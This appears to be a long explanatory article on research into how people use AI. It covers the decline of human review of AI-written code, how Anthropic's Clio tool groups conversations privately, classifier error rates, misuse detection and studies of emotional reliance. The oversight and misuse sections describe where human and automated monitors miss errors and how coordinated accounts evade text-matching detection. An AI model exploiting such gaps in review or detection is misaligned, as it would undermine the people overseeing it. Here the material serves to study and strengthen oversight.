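Human review did not keep up with the number of changes. The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also commented less often, leaving a written comment on 39% of changes at the start and 21% at the end. About half of all changes were still approved without any comment. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before.

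The steady revert rate therefore has several possible explanations. The AI may have written good code, or the automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch. Errors may also have gone unnoticed, because developers revert a change only after someone finds a problem, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. They had no data on outages or defects.

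One company with an unlimited budget for AI tools is not typical, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of code changes with no trace of AI throughout the period, and the rate for changes with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active ones. Among the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, and the number of review comments per line of code roughly halved.

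Programmers notice some of this themselves. In the survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, had less control over its design and spent less time stepping through it to find faults. They reported little change in how often they found and fixed bugs. As with the knowledge workers, these are self-reports, but they fit the review records.

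### What this implies for human oversight

Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. A company can have a person approve every change and still have little of it. The reliance formula, with one addition, shows why. Suppose agents produce *N* pieces of work and people examine a share *v* of them. If people accept a share *o* of the errors in the work they examine, the number of errors that get past them is:

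*N*(1 − *a*)(1 − *v*(1 − *o*))

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of changes contain an error and that reviewers miss half of the errors in the changes they review. The shares of changes reviewed (*v*) are taken from He and colleagues. If 89% of 100 changes are reviewed, about 2.8 errors get through. If 68% of 200 changes are reviewed, 6.6 do. The agents would have to cut their error rate from 5% to about 2.1% to bring that back to 2.8. If reviewers who approve twice as many changes also read them less carefully, the share of errors they miss (*o*) rises and the agents have to improve even more.

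Agents may well improve that much, and automated reviewers will catch some of the errors, but they can miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Vaccaro and colleagues used a second AI model to check the first one's work in their own analysis, and warned that even models from different families may make similar errors.

People therefore have to choose what to examine. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide beforehand which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. One way to choose is to apply the SALT Lab's definition of consequential work and look first for mistakes that hurt other people or cannot easily be undone.

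A company also needs to know whether its reviewers catch errors, which approval counts do not measure. It could adapt the method used in experiments on overreliance and slip a few known, harmless errors into the work that reviewers see. The share they miss would be a direct estimate of *o*.

In experiments on combining people with AI, giving a human reviewer the last word tends to lower accuracy when the AI is better than the reviewer at the task. This is a reasonable argument for phasing out human approval as AI improves. For routine decisions with modest stakes, the argument may be right, and requiring a person's approval could make patients or customers worse off.

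But there are reasons besides average accuracy to keep a person involved. The law may require someone to answer for the decision. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary cases may also stop a rare action that would do serious damage, and an experiment with a few dozen ordinary items would almost never include such a case. But the reviewer has to be able to recognise the dangerous action. Irving and Askell suspected that debate between AI systems helps only judges above some threshold of ability, and reviewing an agent's work may have a similar threshold.

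The findings on learning therefore matter for oversight as well as for careers. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging and code reading because people need both to catch faults in AI-written code, and the participants who had used AI were worse at them. If this persists beyond a single session, companies will rely on reviewers with less practice at finding errors just as the amount of work to review increases. They could counter this by having new staff do some of the work without AI, but that would reduce output in the short run, and a target like the software firm's would discourage it.

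## How companies study millions of conversations

Trials like Bean and colleagues' follow about a thousand people for one sitting. A company that runs a chatbot has a record of what its users asked of their own accord, but the record contains far more conversations than its staff could read. Having staff read them would also be a bad idea, because they contain medical histories, business secrets and sometimes material that would distress the reader. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have language models read the conversations and pass only totals and descriptions to the researchers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic Insights, then called Clio, does this.

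### From a conversation to a named group

To learn what people ask Claude to do, researchers start with a random sample of conversations. They can sample conversations directly, which gives short and long chats the same chance of selection. Or they can sample individual replies by Claude and keep the conversations those came from, which makes a chat with forty replies much more likely to be included than a chat with two. Tamkin and colleagues used the first method for their main study of tasks, which covered a million conversations from one week in October 2024, and the second to compare languages.

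The tool next has Claude answer a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Claude is told to answer open questions in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For the woman with the blood pressure tablets, the answer might be that the user asked whether to halve a medicine after a week of dizziness. Some questions, such as how many messages a conversation contains, need only a simple program.

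To group similar answers, a second model turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a question about "water pills" should get numbers close to those for one about diuretics. A standard method called k-means then places *k* central points among the answers, assigns each answer to its nearest point, and moves each point to the average of its answers. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers choose *k*, which can be many thousands. They keep the exact values of *k* secret because someone running a network of accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

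Claude then reads 50 answers from inside each group and 50 from just outside it to identify what sets the group apart. It writes a two-sentence description of the group and a name of at most ten words. The woman's group might be called "Ask about doses and side effects of prescription drugs".

A small group of conversations could identify someone, so the tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It counts accounts as well because one person might have started a hundred conversations about the same lawsuit. Tamkin and colleagues do not give either minimum. Claude also checks each remaining group's name and description for private details, rating them from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, which is acceptable, means the text narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people.

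Thousands of groups are still too many to browse, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader headings for neighbouring groups, merges headings that overlap, assigns each group to the heading that fits best, and renames the headings to match their contents. After a few rounds, a researcher can start from a few dozen headings and open one, such as health. The whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

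### How well the tool did in tests

Anthropic's staff compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors occurred when a long conversation covered several topics and the summary omitted some. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

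To test the steps together, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%.

Real studies are probably harder than this test, because the researchers gave Clio the correct top-level headings, which it normally has to generate. Conversations written to fit a topic are also likely to be tidier than real ones. When Clio generated its own headings for the same material, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology.

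By Claude's scoring, about 10% of 5,000 real conversations contained private information, as did 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test items. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London later spent two weeks trying to identify users from groups that Anthropic was about to publish. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

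### How the groups can mislead

A badly worded question can produce groups that misrepresent the conversations in them. If a researcher asks what attitude each user has towards doctors, Claude will give an answer even for conversations that contain no evidence of one. It might record the woman as distrusting doctors because she asked a chatbot about her dose, when she was only waiting for an appointment. If the question is what Claude did wrong, Claude will report a fault in every conversation. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", and not to draw conclusions about harm from questions that don't allow such an answer.

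The names can also be too alarming. Claude is instructed to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This makes sense for a safety team, which would rather look into a false alarm than miss a real problem, but a researcher may take the names literally. Anthropic found that a correct answer given without hedging could be labelled "overconfidence", and ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice".

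Group sizes are unreliable counts because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot, cover several topics. If a user asks about her tablets and then about a recipe, the conversation may be counted only under cooking. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends questions with fixed answers, and it suggests using the open groups to find out what each answer covers.

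The published accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Clio did not cover questions about how well Claude behaved or how users felt, which are harder to judge and often more important.

Such errors are difficult to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks. Outside researchers in a 2026 pilot had less opportunity to revise theirs, so they tried them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked on WildChat but produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude, which are less casual and less creative than those in WildChat. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question because it strongly suspected that the wording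 had caused errors in the tool's output.

Anthropic also excludes business customers from its published Clio results and from the pilot. These include companies that give Claude to their staff and companies that build their own products on it. If the woman had asked her pharmacy's chatbot, and it was built on Claude, her question would not be in the sample. The exclusion is especially a problem for conclusions about work, since much of the work may take place in the excluded accounts.

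### Counting rare events

Suppose that in a million conversations, 1,000 people mention that they have stopped taking a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice. Researchers look for them with a classifier, a model that sorts items into fixed categories. It catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. It would flag:

- real cases: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

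The researchers would report about 1,900 cases, of which only 47% would be real. The classifier is good, but ordinary conversations outnumber real cases by 999 to one, so even its small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. If 100,000 people had stopped taking a drug, the same classifier would flag 90,000 real cases and 900 false ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

Researchers who know the error rates can correct the total. If the classifier flags *R* of *N* conversations, catches a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the true number of cases is:

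(*R* − *fN*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (1,899 − 1,000) / 0.899, or 1,000. But the correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary conversations and the researchers believe it is 0.1%, their corrected figure will be about 2,100, more than twice the true number. People would have to label many thousands of ordinary conversations by hand to tell those two rates apart, because a check of 200 would probably turn up no false alarms at either rate.

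False alarms can also hide a trend. If the number of real cases doubled to 2,000, flags would rise from 1,899 to 2,798, an increase of less than 50%. Someone could read the 1,899 flagged conversations in a few weeks and remove the false alarms, but the companies built these tools so that researchers would not read private conversations. The same problem affects OpenAI's classifiers for emotional use and Anthropic's search for conversations that distort users' beliefs, because both look for uncommon events.

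### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's largest study of ordinary use, sorted messages into 24 categories fixed in advance. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. (OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives a figure of 1.5 million conversations.) No researcher read any of the messages. An AI tool removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to a category. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is meaningless without the earlier request for outings for teenagers.

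By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages. Writing had fallen from 36% to 24% over the previous year, while seeking information had risen from 14% to 24%. The woman's question would count as practical guidance, in a subcategory that covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care, so these figures combine questions about heart drugs with questions about skin cream.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages over the whole period, but people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 50 million. The true share may be higher. Each message gets a single category, so a request for help wording an apology to a wife may count as writing. The sample excluded conversations that users had deleted, and people may be more likely to delete the most personal ones. It also excluded anyone who said they were under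 18, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, or used ChatGPT without logging in.

A fixed list suits comparisons over time because its categories don't change, but it cannot reveal a use that nobody thought to include. Clio's groups, by contrast, included dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry", according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account for general readers.

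OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, and cited an Anthropic study in which 33% of work-related Claude conversations did. They attributed the gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude study's focus on conversations that might involve a work task. The units also differ, because OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted conversations.

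Omissions from a sample can also affect trends. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, while programmers were quickly adopting AI. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that much of this work had moved to coding agents and other products outside ChatGPT. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had also excluded business accounts from its sample.

The researchers checked the classifiers against people's judgements of WildChat conversations, and the two mostly agreed. But WildChat's users may not resemble ChatGPT's, a weakness of this kind of check that Anthropic's pilot exposed. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the categories describe what the user intended, which neither a person nor a model can observe directly.

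Another classifier estimated satisfaction from the user's next message. By July 2025, it labelled more than four times as many interactions good as bad. The classifier doesn't measure accuracy, so it could label an interaction good if the user thanked ChatGPT for an answer that gave the wrong dose of a drug.

The researchers compared use across occupations for a smaller group of about 130,000 users. An outside company held the job data, and the researchers could see results only for groups of at least 100 people. If a breakdown contained 99 anaesthetists, they would appear only as part of a broader group such as medical professionals.

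### Interviewing 81,000 users

Anthropic built an interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct research interviews, to learn why people asked their questions and what they did with the answers. Researchers work out a plan with it, and it then asks each person the planned questions in writing, along with follow-ups based on their replies. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first test on 1,250 professionals.

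For a week in December 2025, Anthropic used a pop-up message to offer a 10- to 15-minute interview to people on its consumer plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which the company published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked participants what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values.

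Claude then sorted the answers into categories, assigning each person one main wish but allowing several worries. The most common wish, at 19%, was to do better work by leaving routine tasks to AI. 81% of people said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common worries were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and loss of human autonomy (22%).

These figures depend on the coding rules and on how the interviews went. Many people began by talking about productivity but, when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, said they wanted more time with their families, so their category depended partly on how far the interviewer pressed them. When asked about their worries, 27% of people mentioned unreliability, but the figure rose to 37% when Claude counted everyone who discussed it anywhere in the interview.

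Pew Research Center has shown one way to check this kind of coding. Its staff coded 1,200 open-ended survey answers by hand, compared their codes with a language model's, and revised the model's instructions until the two agreed well enough. Such a check can show that the model follows the rules as a person would, but researchers still have to choose the rules.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic asked only its own users. People who had tried Claude, found it useless and stopped were unlikely to see the pop-up, and those who disliked talking to it had little reason to accept. So it is not surprising that 67% of interviewees viewed AI positively. Nearly half of the interviewees came from North America or Western Europe. Views were more favourable in poorer regions, but Anthropic points out that its users there are probably early adopters. When Anthropic surveyed Americans in general, only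 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That is a good reason not to treat the interviews as public opinion, although it doesn't measure the bias because the question was different.

The order of the questions may have affected the answers too. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, which Anthropic presents as a tension within the same person. But the interviewer asked about hopes first and then about what might go against them, which invites people to name a downside of whatever they had just praised. Anthropic replies that this would have produced similar ratios on every subject, whereas they ranged from 1.6 to 3. That argument is reasonable, though the order could have affected some subjects more than others.

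People's accounts of their own use can also differ from the records. In the first test, 65% of the professionals said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's usage data, the split was almost even, at 47% and 49%. The professionals may have described their habits too favourably, or they may have reworked Claude's output after the conversation, which the usage data would not show. Anthropic also notes that the two groups contained different people. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine a person's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, which would allow it to compare accounts and records for the same people.

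### Finding misuse across many accounts

Anthropic's safety staff use the same grouping method to find people who break its rules, but with fewer privacy protections. They keep the small groups, skip the final privacy check and can trace a group back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results.

Grouping conversations helps reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. A request for search keywords about garden furniture could come from any shop owner, but when many accounts ask for keywords on the same topic in similar ways, someone is probably coordinating them. This is how McCain and Tamkin found the spam network. Tamkin and colleagues describe a second network, whose accounts used the same complicated instructions to draw Claude into sexual role play, and a third case in which several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Some of the offenders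 varied their format enough to evade a search for matching text, but their requests were still grouped together because they had similar meanings.

Authorised staff read some of the conversations in a suspicious group before they close any accounts, since the group can contain innocent users and its name may make it sound worse than it is. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used Clio to look through conversations about politics. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

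The researchers also used Clio to find errors in the classifiers that check conversations for harm. They had Claude rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does and people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because a CV contains so much personal information. They had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

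The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison. Those ratings had matched people's fairly closely on 200 conversations, with a correlation of 0.84, but the comparison would not reveal any kind of harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked.

The method also relies on patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. If a man asked once how to poison a relative with blood pressure tablets, his conversation would probably end up in a large group of innocent questions about the same drug. Anthropic would have to rely on Claude refusing him or on a classifier flagging the conversation.

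## Emotional reliance and wellbeing

Affective use means using a chatbot for emotional support, personal advice or companionship. The woman with the blood pressure tablets would be doing this if she came back the next evening and said that the dizzy spells frighten her and she hasn't told her sister about them. A company can count such conversations with a tool like Clio, but it can't tell from the count whether she is better off. She might feel calmer after each conversation but be lonelier by the end of the year because she has stopped ringing her sister.

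### How common affective use is

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts. The researchers used Clio to remove those mainly about producing content, such as stories and blog posts. They kept the ones in which people turned to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, and counted role play only if the user had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most involved coaching or advice about other people. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

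Anthropic notes in the study's appendix that people who checked the categories had trouble agreeing on a conversation's topic, because users tended to combine several. The study also left out delusions that Claude might reinforce. It covered a product whose makers discourage romantic role play, so the 2.9% figure is a poor guide to apps built for companionship.

It also does not show how many people use Claude this way. If 1,000 people had 35 conversations each, about 1,015 of the 35,000 would be affective. Nearly everyone might have had one, perhaps after a bad day at work, or all of them might have come from 29 people who had no other kind. Anthropic did not analyse individual users, so it could not tell which was closer to the truth, and it acknowledged that this made emotional dependence hard to study.

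ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so even a rare habit among them could matter. If one in a thousand relied heavily on it for emotional support, that would be more than 400,000 people.

Anthropic also found that Claude resisted something the user said or wanted in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Meeting so little resistance may make it easier for people to raise embarrassing subjects, but they could also get used to an "endless empathy" that their friends can't provide.

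Users' language was slightly more positive in their last three messages than in their first three. This is weak evidence that the conversations helped. Anthropic points out that people tend to start with the problem and may sound more neutral once they are discussing what to do about it.

### Three million ChatGPT conversations

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study of ordinary ChatGPT use and a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on both. For the study of ordinary use, the researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to affect people's emotions more than text.

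The team built 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers cover signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problems with self-esteem, problematic use and dependence on the chatbot. Of the 20 more specific classifiers, 12 concern what the user does, such as expressing affection; six concern what the chatbot does, such as using a pet name; and two concern an exchange between them. A specific classifier runs only when the answer to a related broad one is yes. This saves a lot of computing, but it means that the specific classifiers don't run on emotional conversations that the broad ones miss.

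In the basic version, the model checks every message and flags the whole conversation if any message triggers a classifier. Long conversations are therefore more likely to be flagged wrongly. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of ordinary conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with a hundred. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. In their study of ordinary use, they had the model assess each conversation as a whole instead.

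They first tried the classifiers on 398,707 text and voice conversations. Most triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. People choose when to talk, and may do so when they already have something personal to say, so this doesn't show that talking aloud makes them emotional.

For the main study, the researchers repeatedly identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages on a given day. Anyone who entered this group of "power users" stayed in it. The comparison group was a random sample of people who used voice mode. The classifiers made about 36 million judgements on more than 3 million conversations, none of which the researchers read.

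In ChatGPT's voice mode, emotional signs were generally more common among power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs.

The researchers also offered both groups an 11-question survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Power users were slightly more likely to see it that way, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by a change in its voice or personality.

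The survey may have missed some of the most attached people. It appeared on ChatGPT's website, whereas voice mode was at first available only on phones, and people chose whether to respond. The answers correlated with what the classifiers found in the same people's conversations, which is some reason to trust the classifiers.

### The 28-day trial

Records of ordinary use can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonely or lonely people use ChatGPT. The MIT Media Lab therefore led a trial of 981 people, and registered its plan in advance so that readers could check the analysis against it. Fang, Liu and colleagues describe the trial in full in a companion paper. They randomly gave each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three instructions, which made nine groups:

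- version: text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice
- instruction: discuss personal topics, discuss non-personal topics, or talk about anything.

Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or otherwise unhealthy use.

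The instructions had small effects. People told to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they also tended to be less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. People were randomly assigned to these groups, so the differences are evidence about what the instructions caused.

The results for voice are harder to interpret. Phang and colleagues found that voice users had better emotional wellbeing than text users who had spent a similar amount of time on ChatGPT. But the version people were given could affect how long they used it. Suppose an engaging voice keeps people who would have typed for ten minutes talking for 20. Among people who reached 20 minutes, the voice users would then include many casual users, while the text users would mostly be unusually keen, so random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison. The apparent advantage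 of voice also shrank at high levels of use, particularly for the neutral voice.

Heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socialising. This is the trial's best-known result, but it does not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes. The researchers assigned the version and the instruction, but participants decided how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum. People who were lonely at the start also had worse outcomes at the end. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to ChatGPT more.

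Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare one version with another but could not show whether people would have been less lonely without it.

### Six months with Claude users

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users, and in September it surveyed 624 of them again. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compares their answers with records of how they used Claude. People rated their relationships, their satisfaction with life, how capable they felt, and how well they knew their own mind. In March, about 70% said that life was going well or very well, a share similar to that in the general public.

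*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) found almost no relationship between how much people used the Claude.ai chatbot and any of the four ratings, whether use was measured by minutes, active days, number of conversations or how long people had been users. The heaviest users did not give significantly lower ratings either, although the top 1% of this sample is only about 22 people. Heavier users of Claude Code, the programming agent, were slightly more satisfied with life and felt slightly more capable. Income might explain some of that, since people with well-paid jobs may both use the agent more and be happier.

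The ratings were more closely related to what Anthropic calls intentionality, meaning whether people use AI on purpose and feel in control of their use. Most thought they did: 86% said that using AI was a deliberate choice, though 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit. Intentionality correlated with all four ratings:

- self-knowledge: 0.36
- relationships: 0.29
- capability: 0.21
- life satisfaction: 0.17

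A correlation of 0 means two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, about 13% for self-knowledge and 3% for life satisfaction.

The comparison between intentionality and amount of use is not quite fair, because people rated their own intentionality and wellbeing, while the amount of use came from Anthropic's records. Someone who sees herself as sensible may say both that she uses AI deliberately and that she knows her own mind, and the two statements overlap in meaning. Anthropic tried to adjust for people who rate themselves highly on everything. After that, intentionality's links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026),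 a detailed summary in Chinese.

Anthropic wrote its own questions, and the answers were only moderately consistent. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60 to 0.69, which measures how consistently people answer questions on the same scale. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Inconsistent scales make real correlations look weaker, but probably not by enough to explain the results for amount of use. With an alpha of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.16.

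Over the six months, only the capability rating changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. The largest fall on any single question was for building new skills and knowledge, so people may have felt they were learning more slowly rather than getting worse. Changes in Claude use did not explain the decline. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could temporarily make them feel less capable, and Anthropic had no comparison group of non-users.

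The rating is also a poor measure of skill. In interviews, 25% of the youngest group said AI had weakened at least one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported a weakened skill did not rate themselves as significantly less capable overall. Anthropic suggests that they may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. For example, a programmer who can no longer write a function by hand but delivers working software every week might reasonably give herself a 4, so an employer who needed her to check an agent's code would want to test her without AI.

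Among the 578 people interviewed about relationships, 48% said AI had not changed theirs. Some described benefits, such as the 8% who used it to prepare for a conversation with someone. Another 7% said they now turned to AI for help instead of other people, and 4% said it had replaced some of their emotional conversations with people. People's ratings of their relationships did not change significantly between March and September, but the average would hardly move if a few people's relationships got slightly worse.

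Only 28% of the original group answered in September, and those who had stopped using Claude or were doing badly may have been less likely to reply. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, also objected that Anthropic could easily have used established measures, and doubted that the results applied more widely. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed to the company's conflict of interest but thought the findings fitted his own observations, as Faisal reports from interviews by Al Jazeera.

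### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers, led from Stanford University, randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

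For 84.4% of these people, the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT was to get things done rather than to find company. Only 3.2% of the conversation topics that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03). If scores follow a bell curve, a change of this size would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The *p*-value implies that the data are compatible with an extra fall of anywhere from almost zero to about 0.19 standard deviations.

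The two-week group also reported more social support and more in-person contact. On average, their time spent socialising did not rise significantly more than the other group's (*p* = 0.077), but the gap widened over time. They did not work detectably longer or shorter hours, and their mood and general wellbeing did not detectably improve.

Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, which is larger than 0.10, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that the effect grew. People in the two-week group said they were using AI less than the others, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. If their use had returned to normal, the break may have restarted habits, such as a weekly call to a friend, that continued afterwards.

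Participants knew they had given up AI, so they may have reported the effects they expected a break to have. They also had a reason to feel pleased with themselves, since they earned a bonus of $80 for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. But pride or a wish to please the researchers would probably have improved their reported mood too, and their reported mood did not improve.

More people dropped out of the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 86% of the others. Reweighting the results to allow for this gave similar estimates. A harder problem is that everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone too attached to AI to accept the offer, and the effect may matter most for those people.

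In written answers, 41.5% of the two-week group described better social interactions, and about as many noticed little or no change. In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues about things they would otherwise have asked an AI. A similar share of Anthropic's interviewees, 7%, described the opposite switch, asking an AI instead of other people. People can make that switch without treating a chatbot as a friend. If the woman used to ring her sister to ask about the tablets, they probably also talked about the sister's children and plans for Sunday, and she misses that conversation when she asks a chatbot instead.

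### How both studies can be right

Anthropic found that heavier users rated their relationships about as highly as lighter users did. This can be reconciled with Zhao and colleagues' finding that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI.

An effect as small as the one in the Stanford trial would barely show in Anthropic's data. A difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, which most people would call almost no relationship. Anthropic was also comparing heavier Claude users with lighter ones, not users with non-users, so the expected correlation is probably even smaller.

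Differences between people could also hide the effect. Suppose heavy users tend to have busy jobs with plenty of colleagues, and without AI would be 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than light users. If AI makes them lonelier by the same amount, the two groups will look equally lonely, even though every heavy user would gain from using it less. The Stanford researchers avoided this problem by assigning the break at random.

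Minutes of use may be the wrong thing to measure, because they don't show whether AI has replaced contact with other people. A programmer might spend six hours with an agent on work she would otherwise have done alone, and lose no contact with anyone. Someone else might ask a chatbot three quick questions that he would otherwise have asked his wife, his neighbour and a colleague. The Stanford data fit this idea, because daily time spent with AI made no difference to how much people gained from the break. People with older ChatGPT accounts did gain more, perhaps because they had got used to asking it first.

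The studies also differed in their participants and measures. Anthropic asked Claude users a few questions of its own about their relationships, while the Stanford team gave ChatGPT users an established loneliness scale. Their measures of overall wellbeing were more alike, and neither study found a clear link between it and AI use.

How deliberately people use a chatbot might also explain part of the difference. A deliberate user may notice when a question would be better put to a friend, and so lose little by using a chatbot. But the influence could run the other way, as Anthropic itself points out. Someone with few friends to ask has less reason to stop and think before opening the app.

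### A study to separate the explanations

A larger trial could combine the two approaches. Before it began, everyone would answer Anthropic's questions and a standard loneliness scale, and would share their usage records. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of five groups for eight weeks, with the same pay and the same browser extension:

- people who use AI as usual
- people who cannot use AI assistants
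- people who keep AI but lose another website on which they spend about as much time
- people who keep AI, but have to type what they want from it before each conversation
- people who keep AI, but first see a question asking whether someone they know could help.

If AI makes people lonelier because they ask it for help instead of asking other people, loneliness should fall in the group without AI and in the group reminded of people they could ask. If the benefit comes from spare time, or from the satisfaction of giving something up, losing access to another website should help about as much as losing access to AI. If the benefit comes from using AI deliberately, typing a purpose should help even though the extension never mentions other people.

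The first survey would test whether Anthropic and the Stanford team can both be right about the same people. Both would be right if how much people used AI was unrelated to how lonely they were at the start, and blocking AI still reduced their loneliness.

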